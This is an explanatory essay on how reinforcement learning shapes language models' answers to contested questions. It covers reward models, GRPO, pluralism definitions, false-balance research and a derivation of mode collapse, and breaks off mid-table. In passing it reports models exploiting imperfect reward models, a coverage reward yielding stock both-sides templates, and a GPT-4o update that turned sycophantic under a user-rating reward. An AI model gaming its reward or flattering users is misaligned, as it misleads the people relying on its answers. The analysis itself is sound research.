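# Can reinforcement learning reward viewpoint diversity without producing formulaic both-sidesism?

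## How reinforcement learning shapes a model's answers to contested questions

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. The first stage of training supplies most of its knowledge, and the later stages, called post-training, turn it into an assistant that answers questions in a certain manner. Reinforcement learning is one of the main tools of post-training. The model produces answers, something scores them, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process has a good deal of influence over whether a user who asks about a contested question gets one side's case, a refusal or a survey of views.

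Developers increasingly want models to survey the viewpoints on contested questions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an industry that has moved from frequent refusals towards balance on controversial issues. One natural way to train for balance is to score each answer by how many viewpoints it covers. But the model may then learn a single layout that scores well and use it on every question, including those with nothing to balance.

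A reward that simply counts viewpoints treats all questions alike, but a sensible adviser would answer the following three differently. "Should assisted dying be legal?" is mostly about values, since two people can agree on every fact and still differ over how to weigh a person's control over their own death against the risk of pressure on the old and the ill. "Do vaccines cause autism?" has a settled answer, which is no. "Should the country build more nuclear power?" involves both evidence about a reactor's cost and carbon savings and a value judgment about how much weight to give a small chance of a grave accident.

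### From raw text to a reward model

In pretraining, developers train a network on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with similar questions about Germany and then Italy. Given the assisted dying question, it might continue with a newspaper column in favour, a forum post against, or the next item on an exam paper.

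In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good answers and train the model on them with the same next-token method, except that only the answer's tokens count. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose recipe many others followed, was trained on about 10,000 such examples, and Tülu 3, a later open recipe, used about a million. This stage can already give the model a house style. If most of the example answers on political topics run "some argue, others argue", the model will learn that pattern before reinforcement learning begins.

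Then come preferences. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one, and developers use the choices to train a reward model, usually a copy of the language model altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer. The standard version rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

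Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two answers' scores. Only the difference between them affects the probability. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a one-point lead for A means about a 73% chance that an annotator picks it. Training adjusts the scores to best fit the recorded choices. So if half the annotators strongly prefer an essay for assisted dying and half strongly prefer one against, the best fit gives both essays the same score, as it would if no annotator had a preference.

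The scores also depend on who the annotators are and what they find easy to approve. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) noted in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that OpenAI had picked annotators partly for agreement with its own researchers. Roughly half of the annotators were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals, and roughly half were aged 25 to 34. The paper also cited evidence that annotators who have to choose text satisfying certain constraints can come to prefer evasive or unsubstantive answers. Annotators with that preference may reward a vague survey of "both sides", which is evasive but still looks like an answer.

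### The objective and its penalty

The last step gives the whole procedure its name, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model in training is now called the policy, written $\pi$, and it amounts to a probability distribution over possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. A frozen copy from before this step serves as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training looks for the policy that maximises

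$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

that is, the average reward of its answers minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model, averaged over prompts. The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates what people want. A policy with complete freedom to chase the score ends up exploiting the approximation, and Lambert gives repeated text and sudden switches of language as symptoms. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it started.

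Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. The training program estimates it by sampling answers from the policy, subtracting each answer's log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the policy, and averaging the differences. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical.

The divergence is averaged over the policy's own answers, so it rises sharply when the policy often gives an answer that the reference model would almost never give, but an answer that the policy has stopped giving adds nothing directly. If the reference model argues for assisted dying half the time and against it half the time, and the policy always argues for it, the divergence is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69. With β at 0.04, the penalty for dropping one side of the debate altogether is less than 0.03 points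 of reward. (The exact optimum multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so the probability of an answer the reference model can give never reaches zero, but at small β it can come close.) The penalty therefore does more to keep the policy's language normal than to preserve its range of views.

RLHF in this form is now only one part of post-training. The current recipes Lambert describes have many rounds. Developers train several specialist models and merge their skills into one, and they use a growing share of the computation for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. Answers to the assisted dying question can't be checked that way, so their score still has to come from a reward model, another language model acting as judge, or a formula that a designer writes.

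### Group relative policy optimization

The objective leaves open how to carry out the update. A common choice, and the one behind some of the work on rewarding viewpoint coverage, is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. For each question it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of answers from the current policy.
2. Score each answer.
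3. Subtract the group's mean score from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Update the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, with a cap on the size of the change and the KL penalty still in force.

*DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question and a β of 0.04. Older methods train a second network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO doesn't need one because it compares each answer with the others in its group.

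The score can be based on any measure. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) bases it largely on the share of a reference list of viewpoints that an answer covers. Suppose four answers to the nuclear power question cover 20%, 40%, 40% and 60% of such a list. The mean is 0.4 and the standard deviation about 0.14, so the advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The update pushes the policy towards the 60% answer and away from the 20% answer, but neither towards nor away from the two 40% answers.

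When answers are scored on a curve and every answer in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *RePO* (2025) notes that this happens more as the policy's answers become less varied, a common complaint about GRPO. If the answers nearly tie, dividing by the spread magnifies the small differences that remain. Scores of 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.41 produce exactly the same advantages as scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1. So when answers are otherwise level, a phrase that adds 0.01 to one answer's score is reinforced as strongly as one that adds a full point. Lambert discusses this bias towards low-spread questions, along with a variant that drops the division but gives less weight to questions where only one or two answers succeed.

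*DeepSeekMath* also hints at how reinforcement learning changes a model's answers. Training raised the accuracy of a majority vote over many sampled answers, but not the chance that at least one of them was right. The model could already produce most of the correct solutions, and training made them more frequent. This helps in mathematics, but on a contested question such as assisted dying, making the favoured answer more frequent makes other defensible answers rarer.

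### Two kinds of diversity

What counts as "rarer" depends on whether one looks for variety within a single answer or across several. Suppose a user asks a model whether assisted dying should be legal, and the answer sets out three views: that competent adults should control the end of their own lives, that a legal option would put pressure on disabled and elderly people, and that the law should allow it only in terminal illness and under strict safeguards. This answer has high within-answer diversity. If another model answers the same question three times and argues for only one of those views each time, a different one in each answer, its within-answer diversity is low but its across-answer diversity is high.

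If a million users each ask once, the first model gives them all the same answer, which presents three views. The second gives each user only one of those views and doesn't mention the other two, though all three appear across the population. These behaviors roughly match two ideals that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguishes: Overton pluralism, where the model presents all the reasonable answers, and distributional pluralism, where its answers match the frequencies found in a chosen population.

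Training can increase the variety of views within each answer while reducing the variety between answers. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, sampled five answers to each of 434 controversial questions from the small Llama 2 base model and from its chat version, which Meta had trained with human feedback. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly gave a plain yes or no, and its answers varied from sample to sample. The chat model mostly answered "both", varied little between samples, and wrote about eleven times as much per answer. Lake and colleagues conclude that the variety had largely moved inside individual answers, and that most of what had disappeared was unhelpful.

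This is a fair reading of their data, though the models are old and the label "both" needs careful interpretation. One of their questions is about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and an answer that presents both perspectives on it gets the same label as a careful answer on a real controversy.

Mode collapse is an extreme loss of diversity across answers, in which the policy concentrates on one or a few answers even though others are about as good. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this pressure to the first term of the objective, which maximises average reward, rather than to the KL penalty, which counteracts it. A collapsed policy can still appear to offer diverse views to someone who reads a single answer, because the answer it repeats may survey five views.

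### One stock answer, two faults

Here is an answer of the kind a badly designed coverage reward might produce:

> This is a complex issue, and people feel strongly about it. Supporters say there are good reasons to take the idea seriously. Critics say the risks and the evidence point the other way. In the end, it depends on what matters most to you.

Anyone could paste this answer under all three questions without changing a word. On assisted dying, it is appropriately even-handed, but it gives no reason that any actual supporter or opponent holds, so a reader learns nothing about the subject. On vaccines, it also misleads a worried parent into thinking the matter is open. The nuclear version falls somewhere between, because "it depends on what matters most to you" is true of how to weigh accident risk but not of what reactors cost.

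The first fault is template convergence, in which answers to different questions take on the same layout and stock reasons. Readers can detect it only by comparing several answers. A reader who saw the paragraph above only once might take it for a cautious opening.

Habits may spread between questions in this way. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that when reinforcement learning narrowed a model's answers on problems it had solved, the variety of its answers on unsolved problems also fell below that of the base model. The paper studied reasoning problems with checkable answers and measured variety by counting different final answers, so extending the finding to layouts and arguments is only a reasonable guess. Some rewards explicitly favor a fixed form. Fu and colleagues add a small bonus, at most 0.05, for lines that begin "In the perspective of", followed by a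 name and an explanation. They do this because their similarity model scores uniform lines more reliably, and they have the policy write a summary in ordinary prose for the user.

The second fault is false balance, which means giving positions similar standing when the evidence for them is very unequal. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of slanted writing in journalism, attributes it to well-meaning writers who present both sides on verifiable facts, a practice that works for opinions and interpretations. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats "bothsidesism" as another name for false balance, and lists vague attributions such as "critics say" as a separate technique. The two terms are still worth distinguishing. False balance is a property of an answer and can be judged by comparing the answer with the evidence, while both-sidesism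 is the underlying habit of presenting opposed sides whether or not the question calls for it. On a question like assisted dying, the habit does no visible harm.

False balance and formulaic wording can occur separately. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) gives an example in which a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. The bad answer mentions research on the timing of developmental milestones and on vaccine ingredients, and calls the science "complex and still debated". Because these details are specific to this question, a check for stock phrasing might well miss the answer, even though it is a clear case of false balance. The good answer says that the scientific consensus strongly rejects the link and that the original study was retracted for fraud, then offers to explain why the claim fails.

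It is easy to overstate how often models fall into false balance on settled science. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested the expectation that models would retreat into "both sides" language when users sounded sceptical of science. None of the three models did, and their scores for false balance stayed near the bottom of the scale at every level of scepticism. Under pressure, the Llama model used language asserting the consensus nearly three times as often, while its hedging did not reliably change. Asserting the consensus more often is right for vaccines, but it could also become a stock answer, and "the scientific consensus is clear" would not help someone asking about assisted dying.

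## Deciding which questions call for several viewpoints, and in what form

A reward for coverage needs a list of viewpoints to count, so someone has to decide before training which questions get a list and which views go on it. A mistake in either decision can affect what the model learns. Suppose a designer gives the vaccine question a list with two entries, "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism". An answer that reports only the scientific finding covers half the list and scores 0.5, while an answer that presents both positions scores 1. If GRPO compares these two answers, the update favours the misleading one, and more accurate viewpoint detection would only make this happen more reliably.

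The designer also has to choose how the model should answer a question that counts as open. It could set out all the views in each answer, argue for one on request, or vary its answers the way a population's answers vary.

### Correct answers and reasonable ones

Much of the work on these choices takes its vocabulary from Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. Their definitions concern a query $x$, a response $y$ and a model $\mathcal{M}$:

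- A correct answer is one that someone can conclusively verify, or one that the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would agree with.
- A reasonable answer is one that has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or one that significant swaths of the population would agree with. Further restrictions, such as safety rules, may apply from above.
- The Overton window is the set of all reasonable answers, $W(x) = \{y \in \mathcal{Y} \mid (x,y) \in \mathcal{R}\}$, where $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible answers and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of query–answer pairs in which the answer is reasonable. (In political science the term means the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.)
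- A model is Overton-pluralistic if its output is the whole window, $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$. A single response can achieve this by synthesising all the reasonable answers.
- A model is steerably pluralistic with respect to a set of attributes $A$, such as values, schools of thought or groups of people, if its response $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ faithfully reflects whichever attribute $a$ in $A$ it receives along with the query.
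- A model is distributionally pluralistic with respect to a reference population $G$ if it is as likely as $G$ to give any particular response to a prompt.

Under the definition $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$, a response fails if it includes an unreasonable answer or omits a reasonable one. Sorensen and colleagues therefore mention both precision (how much of what the response presents belongs in the window) and recall (how much of the window it presents). Coverage is recall, so a reward based on coverage alone doesn't penalise a response for including a view outside the window.

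The definitions of "correct" and "reasonable" each contain an "or", which causes trouble on the vaccine question. Suppose 15% of a population believe vaccines cause autism. That is plausibly a significant swath, so "yes" counts as a reasonable answer and enters the window, however strong the evidence against it. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the window for queries that have no single established correct answer, so the sensible reading is that a designer looks for a correct answer first and builds a window only if there isn't one. But the formula for $W(x)$ doesn't include that condition, so a program that implements it literally will include the false claim in the window.

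The "or" matters for assisted dying because evidence can't settle a question of values, so a view gets into the window mainly because many people hold it. This works for widely held positions, but less well for a careful view that few people have thought about, such as that the law should allow assisted dying but keep doctors out of it. Hardly anyone would mention that view in a survey, even though nobody could dismiss it on the evidence.

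The nuclear question has both problems. The belief that a power station could explode like an atomic bomb may be common enough to pass as reasonable, although reactor fuel is far too weakly enriched to do so. One of the better arguments for building reactors is that a grid running mostly on wind and sun becomes expensive without some supply that is always available. Energy modellers know this argument well, but many voters have never heard it. A rule that accepts views that are popular or supported by evidence would let in the error because it is popular, and the argument only because of its evidence. If the rule required both popularity and evidence, it would exclude the argument along with the error.

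A minimum level of support doesn't solve this either. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping the responses by meaning, and then polling people on which groups are reasonable, perhaps with a support threshold. A threshold of 20% would exclude a vaccine belief with 15% support, but also a religious minority's objection to assisted dying if 12% of people shared it. No single threshold suits both cases, because popularity is at least some reason to let the holders of a moral position be heard but has little bearing on whether a factual claim is true.

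They also suggest listing the unreasonable answers and using an entailment model, which checks whether one text implies another, to detect them in a response. This suits questions about vaccines, where the false claims are few and familiar. It suits assisted dying less well, because the designer would have to list in advance every view that nobody should take seriously.

### The same decision in the classroom

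Teachers face a version of this problem, and philosophers of education have argued about it for years. They distinguish directive teaching, in which the teacher endorses a position, from nondirective teaching, in which the teacher stays neutral. Whether people disagree is not a sufficient test for when to stay neutral, because it doesn't specify how many people must disagree. Some people deny that the Holocaust happened, but a history teacher has no duty to be neutral about it. Requiring the disagreement to be reasonable deals with this case, but the test then depends on whether the views are reasonable rather than how many people hold them.

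Michael Hand defended the epistemic criterion in his 2008 article "What Should We Teach as Controversial?" In the formulation that Warnick and Smith discuss, a teacher should treat a matter as controversial when people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Holocaust denial and the claim that vaccines cause autism fail this test, however popular they become. Assisted dying passes as long as there are competent arguments on more than one side. The criterion also applies to moral questions, so a teacher can treat the wrongness of slavery as settled regardless of public opinion.

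A designer could apply the criterion to each candidate view separately and keep those that aren't contrary to reason. This would produce the list of views needed for a coverage reward, which would include the argument about wind and sun but not the claim about the exploding reactor.

Warnick and Smith, who are among Hand's critics, argue that defenders of the criterion overlook how many dimensions controversy has. Emily Robertson's work, which the U.S. Intellectual History Blog summarises, helps to show what is lost when a question is classed only as open or closed. Robertson separates disagreements between experts and a significant part of the public from disagreements among experts alone, and reserves "maximum controversy" for disputes that divide experts, persist, stir emotions and concern the public. The dispute over whether vaccines cause autism is between experts and part of the public,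 while the dispute over the likely cost of the next reactor is closer to one among experts. Assisted dying stirs emotions and concerns the public, but there is no body of experts whose agreement would settle it.

These distinctions affect the answer a user should get even when the verdict is the same. "Do vaccines cause autism?" and "Is 91 a prime number?" are both closed questions. But a worried parent who asks the first has probably heard the false claim, and an explanation of where it came from and why it is wrong is more useful than a bare "no". So a model may need to describe a view that falls outside the window, and a test for false balance that only searched for mentions of that view would penalize a good answer.

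Others dispute how far the criterion should reach. *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014) is part of an exchange over whether it should be the only way to identify controversial issues. Tillson (2017), in *When to Teach for Belief*, defends it for "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments. Public reason liberals would limit the criterion because they hold, roughly, that public institutions should act only on grounds that all politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, replies that this restriction either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when its defenders try to avoid them. Hand still defends the criterion against its critics in *Revisited* (2026).

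The public reason objection is the most serious one for an AI developer. Under the epistemic criterion, a company whose staff found the case for assisted dying decisive could declare the question settled and train a model to tell everyone so. Opponents would object that nobody gave the company that authority, and it's hard to see a good reply. The objection is weaker for vaccines, since the studies are public and anyone with the training can check them.

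The criterion also lacks a practical procedure for deciding what is contrary to reason, whereas a poll at least gives a number that someone else can try to reproduce. Annotators or a judge model, each with their own leanings, would have to apply the criterion to thousands of training questions, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that relying on expert annotators may be hard to scale.

The most defensible rule probably treats factual claims and value judgments differently. Evidence alone should decide whether a factual claim is included, while a position that rests on values should need either wide support or a competent argument. A few moral questions, such as whether slavery is wrong, should be treated as settled. Which questions belong in that group is open to dispute in borderline cases, but the evidence requirement for factual claims prevents most false balance.

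### What false balance does to readers

The case for deciding which questions call for several viewpoints rests partly on studies of journalism. In *Balance as Bias* (2004), Maxwell and Jules Boykoff randomly sampled 636 articles about global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% of the relevant coverage gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural fluctuations explain it. About 35% presented both but emphasised the human contribution. Scientists were much less divided than the coverage made them appear.

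This study measured what newspapers printed, but readers might have discounted it. Derek Koehler tested that possibility in two experiments published in 2016. Participants saw a numerical summary of how experts had divided on a series of issues, near-unanimous on some and split on others. Some participants also read a comment from an expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling the near-unanimous issues from the split ones, even though they had also seen the numbers. Reading opposing comments seems to make experts look more evenly divided than they are, even when readers know the count.

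Megan Imundo and David Rapp found a similar effect with climate change in *When Fairness Is Flawed* (2021). Readers who saw both sides gave lower estimates of scientific agreement. A short statement of where the weight of the evidence lay reduced the effect.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a poorly defined Overton window may lead a model into false balance, and suggest that the model present the support or certainty for each reasonable answer along with its content. Koehler's participants had something close to this, in the form of exact counts, and were still misled. The readers in Imundo and Rapp's experiments did better with a sentence stating what to conclude about the evidence. The materials differ too much for a firm comparison, but a designer could reasonably prefer such a sentence to numbers. An answer about vaccines, for example, should start with the finding and shouldn't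 give the discredited claim an equally long paragraph with a percentage attached.

Even then, it isn't obvious whether "support" means the share of the public that holds a view, the share of relevant experts who do, or the strength of the evidence. On vaccines these measures differ sharply, and "15% of people believe this" is misleading beside a claim that large studies have refuted. On assisted dying, some readers will mistake a position's popularity in polls for merit. The remedy therefore fits factual claims better than moral positions, where it's more useful to explain who holds a view and what they care about.

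A second difficulty is that the model has to identify the level of support and express it accurately. Sorensen and colleagues noted in 2024 that models did this poorly. Models have improved a lot since then, but a reward that favored statements of support without checking them would still encourage made-up percentages.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is a public document on how the company wants its models to behave. Its section on taking an objective point of view, in the version of 27 October 2025, distinguishes factual questions from moral ones. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as the legality of euthanasia, it should generally present laws, social norms and varying cultural perspectives without taking a stance. But it should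 state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as genocide and slavery, are wrong.

This settles two of the running questions. Assisted dying is nearly the same as OpenAI's own example, and vaccines belong in the same category as the flat Earth. Nuclear power falls between the categories. The closest guidance is a general instruction, for topics with multiple perspectives, to give the strongest arguments for each position and allocate attention in proportion to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". Acceptance and evidential support can conflict, as they can in the definition of a reasonable answer. A plain coverage score also doesn't fit this instruction, because it gives every view on the list the same credit.

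OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. In one example, a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. The approved answer is an immediate yes, and the rejected one begins almost word for word like a stock answer: "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives".

On open questions, though, the approved examples have similar layouts. The answer on taxing the wealthy has a paragraph of benefits, a paragraph that starts with "However", and a final sentence about balancing revenue, economic impact and fairness. One approved answer on affirmative action describes what proponents argue, then what critics believe, and then asks for the user's take. These answers do contain arguments specific to their subjects, such as the risk that wealthy people move their money abroad. But a judge model that scored answers by how closely they resembled these examples would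 probably reward the layout as well.

OpenAI's objective stance is a default that users and developers can override, so a student preparing for a debate can ask for one side. But in ChatGPT, OpenAI doesn't want third-party customisation to introduce biases or omissions that would undermine a user's ability to form an informed opinion.

OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the December 2025 update mainly added principles for teenage users, and the 18 August 2026 update clarified, among other things, how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This guidance matters for a question like "Why do vaccines cause autism?", which has a false premise. A classifier that sorted questions by their wording might label it a request for reasons, leading the model to list some.

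OpenAI's reason for this general restraint is political. *Our approach to the Model Spec* argues that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, it would be adjudicating morality at a very broad level. The argument concerns instructions, but it is close to public reason liberals' worry about schools. The rule on slavery shows that OpenAI doesn't apply the argument in every case, and few people would want it to.

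Anthropic's guidance consists of traits, short first-person statements that it trains its Claude models to fit. Its account of its work on political even-handedness lists several that it has used since early 2024. In one, Claude tries to discuss political topics objectively and fairly, and avoids strong partisan stances on issues that it believes are complex and "where I believe reasonable people can disagree". This is closer to Hand's criterion than to a headcount, because it depends on whether people *can* reasonably disagree, regardless of polls. OpenAI gives popularity a larger role by appealing to levels of acceptance. Another of Anthropic's traits rules out rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views, which may limit how far Claude should go in arguing one side on request.

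Anthropic and OpenAI probably agree on nearly all cases, but both leave the hardest part, deciding which viewpoints are legitimate, to judgment. Anthropic relies on the phrase "reasonable people", and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts one-sided coverage as bias only where there are "multiple, legitimate viewpoints". Anyone building a reward needs a label for every training question, so they will have to supply a test of the kind that Hand and the critics argue over.

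A written standard also doesn't work unless the reward is consistent with it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree, although the *Model Spec* explicitly discourages this. OpenAI traced the problem in part to an added reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The same could happen with balance if a developer wrote a careful rule against false neutrality but rewarded responses for the number of sides they presented.

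### Whose disagreement, and which kind of pluralism

Once a question counts as open, someone has to supply the list of viewpoints. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, reviewed 70 works available by mid-October 2026 and concluded that the field often conflates these issues. In their framework, anyone who claims that a model is pluralistic has to specify an objective (one of the three kinds of pluralism) and a human reference (the people whose judgments define success). The reference may be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup.

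The question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets shows how the three objectives differ. An answer meets the test for Overton pluralism if it covers the defensible positions, such as expanding broadly, expanding with exemptions and keeping current access. To test steerable pluralism, a tester might tell the model to prioritise access for people with limited mobility and check that it does so coherently. To test distributional pluralism, the tester compares how often the model picks each position with how often people do, say 50%, 30% and 20%. A model can pass any one of these tests and fail the others. Even if a model produces many different answers, real people may not hold any of them.

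The human reference matters because a population's overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for its groups:

$$p(y) = w_1\,p_1(y) + w_2\,p_2(y) + \dots + w_n\,p_n(y)$$

Different group figures can produce the same population average. In Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical example, two groups of equal size answer a two-option question, and option A is chosen by 80% of one group and 20% of the other. A model that reverses these figures still gets the overall 50–50 split exactly right. The total variation distance between the model's figures and the true ones, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in the probability of each answer, is 0 for the population and 0.6 for each group. On assisted dying, such a model could attribute religious people's views to secular people and vice versa, and checking only the overall split would not reveal the error.

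A related problem is that lists of viewpoints can omit the views of small groups. Suppose that people with a certain disability make up 2% of a population and have a distinctive objection to legal assisted dying. A representative survey of 1,000 people would reach about 20 of them. Even if all 20 raised the objection, it would have 2% support, and a 5% threshold would remove it. Yet the law may affect this group more than anyone else. A designer can survey the group separately, but that takes more work and requires deciding which groups deserve it.

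There is little published work to follow here. Only 29 of the 70 works Wu and Bodhwani reviewed specified both an objective and an empirically grounded human reference. Some fell under more than one combination of the two, which gave 38 assignments in all: 18 to distributional pluralism, 16 to steerable pluralism and four to Overton pluralism. The steerable assignments were all for countries or subgroups, while the Overton ones all used a population as a whole. The counts depend on the review's search rules, so it may have missed an Overton window built for a country or subgroup. Still, Overton pluralism, the form a coverage reward aims at, seems to have had the least attention of the three.

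Distributional pluralism is usually the wrong default for an assistant that gives advice. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for simulating populations and piloting surveys, where the aim is to reproduce what people think. They also point out that it repeats common opinions even when these are harmful, and that a general-purpose assistant has no obvious population to match. If a model matched a hypothetical population in which 15% believe that vaccines cause autism, it would tell about 15% of the people who asked that vaccines cause autism. A user who asked about assisted dying would get one of the population's views at random.

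Under steerable pluralism, the model answers from a particular perspective when asked to. Someone who asks for the strongest case against assisted dying should get one that opponents of assisted dying would recognise, without a rebuttal in the middle. The designer has to decide which perspectives the model may adopt, which is as much a judgment call as deciding which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broadly defined attributes can hide differences among the people they describe. Asking a model to "answer as a Catholic would" could easily produce a caricature, given how much Catholics differ among themselves.

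That leaves Overton pluralism as the default for open questions, unless the answer has to be too short for it, as when a user demands a single word. Mixed questions need one more step. A useful one comes from *Teaching Contested Science*, a proposal for teachers, which separates empirical claims from the ways people apply them and has students trace how different values lead to different policies from the same evidence.

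For nuclear power, this means the model first gives the best available account of the facts. Reactors emit very little carbon over their lifetimes, and recent projects in Europe and the United States have run years late and far over budget. Then it explains where people disagree. Someone who gives most weight to cutting emissions may accept the price in case wind and solar fall short. Someone who wants the fastest cut in emissions for each pound spent may prefer to build wind and solar instead, and a third person may not accept even a small chance of an accident that forces a city to evacuate. The coverage list for this question should contain only these positions and their reasons. The figures on cost and carbon need a separate check for accuracy, because otherwise a model could earn credit for including a wrong figure.

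The table shows how these choices apply when a user asks each question in neutral terms. The last column shows how to respond when the user wants a particular view.

| Question | Default form | Why | If the user asks for one viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should assisted dying be legal? | Overton pluralism, with views drawn from the country concerned and from the people the law would affect most | People who agree on the facts still disagree, and a single view would hide the others from the user | Steerable pluralism: argue the view as its holders would |
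| Do vaccines cause autism? | No pluralism: the answer is no, with an explanation of why the claim fails | The evidence settles it, and the number of believers doesn't change that | Describe what believers think and why, without presenting the claim as true |
| Should the country build more nuclear power? (costs, emissions, safety record) | One account of the evidence, with the uncertainty stated | These are factual matters, though experts disagree on some forecasts | Keep the same facts, whichever side the user wants |
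| Should the country build more nuclear power? (whether the benefits justify the costs and risks) | Overton pluralism, with each view tied to the value behind it | The same evidence supports different policies for people with different priorities | Steerable pluralism, within the facts |

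## Why ordinary preference training narrows the range of views

Before preference training, a model might argue for legal assisted dying in half of its answers and against it in the other half. If 60% of annotators prefer the answers in favour, the policy that maximises the RLHF objective under common settings will argue in favour more than 98% of the time, rather than about 60%. This loss of across-answer diversity follows from a few lines of algebra, and it occurs even when the reward model is accurate and the optimisation works perfectly.

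### The policy that maximises the objective

For a single prompt, RLHF looks for the probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximise

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

subject to the probabilities adding up to 1. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation using a Lagrange multiplier λ, the standard device for maximising under a constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

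$$r(y) - \beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

Solving for $\ln \pi(y)$ leaves $\ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) + r(y)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every answer. Taking exponentials and putting the prompt $x$ back in produces the optimal policy:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerator over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1.

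$Z(x)$ is impossible to compute in practice, because there are too many possible answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, avoid the problem by comparing two answers. Dividing one probability by the other cancels $Z(x)$, and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1) - r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

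So the odds between two answers depend on their odds under the reference model and on the gap between their rewards divided by β. The left-hand side is a logarithm, so the odds grow exponentially with the reward gap. Suppose the reference model gives two answers the same probability, one scores 0.1 more than the other, and β is 0.001, a value that GX-Chen and colleagues describe as common. The odds in favour of the higher-scoring answer are then $e^{100}$ to 1, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$ to 1, so the other answer would in practice never appear, even if it were nearly as good.

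The formula also applies to whole viewpoints. A model can argue for assisted dying in many wordings, and if they all earn the same reward, their total probability follows the same equation.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 98/2

RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry model to estimate the reward gap between two answers from annotators' choices. Under that model, the odds that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B are $e^{r_A - r_B}$ to 1, where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the answers' rewards. If 60 out of 100 annotators choose the answer in favour of assisted dying, the rewards that best fit the data reproduce those odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1. The reward gap is therefore $\ln 1.5$, about 0.405.

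If the reference model takes each side equally often, its term in the log-ratio is zero, and the odds of the majority view under the optimal policy are $e^{0.405/\beta}$, which equals $1.5^{1/\beta}$. With β at 1, the odds are 1.5 to 1, and the majority view keeps its 60% share. With β at 0.1, the odds are $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, and the majority view makes up about 98.3% of answers.

The table shows how often the optimal policy would give the less popular answer if the reference model were even-handed. The third column of results uses the β from *DeepSeekMath*.

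| Annotators' split | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 | β = 0.01 |
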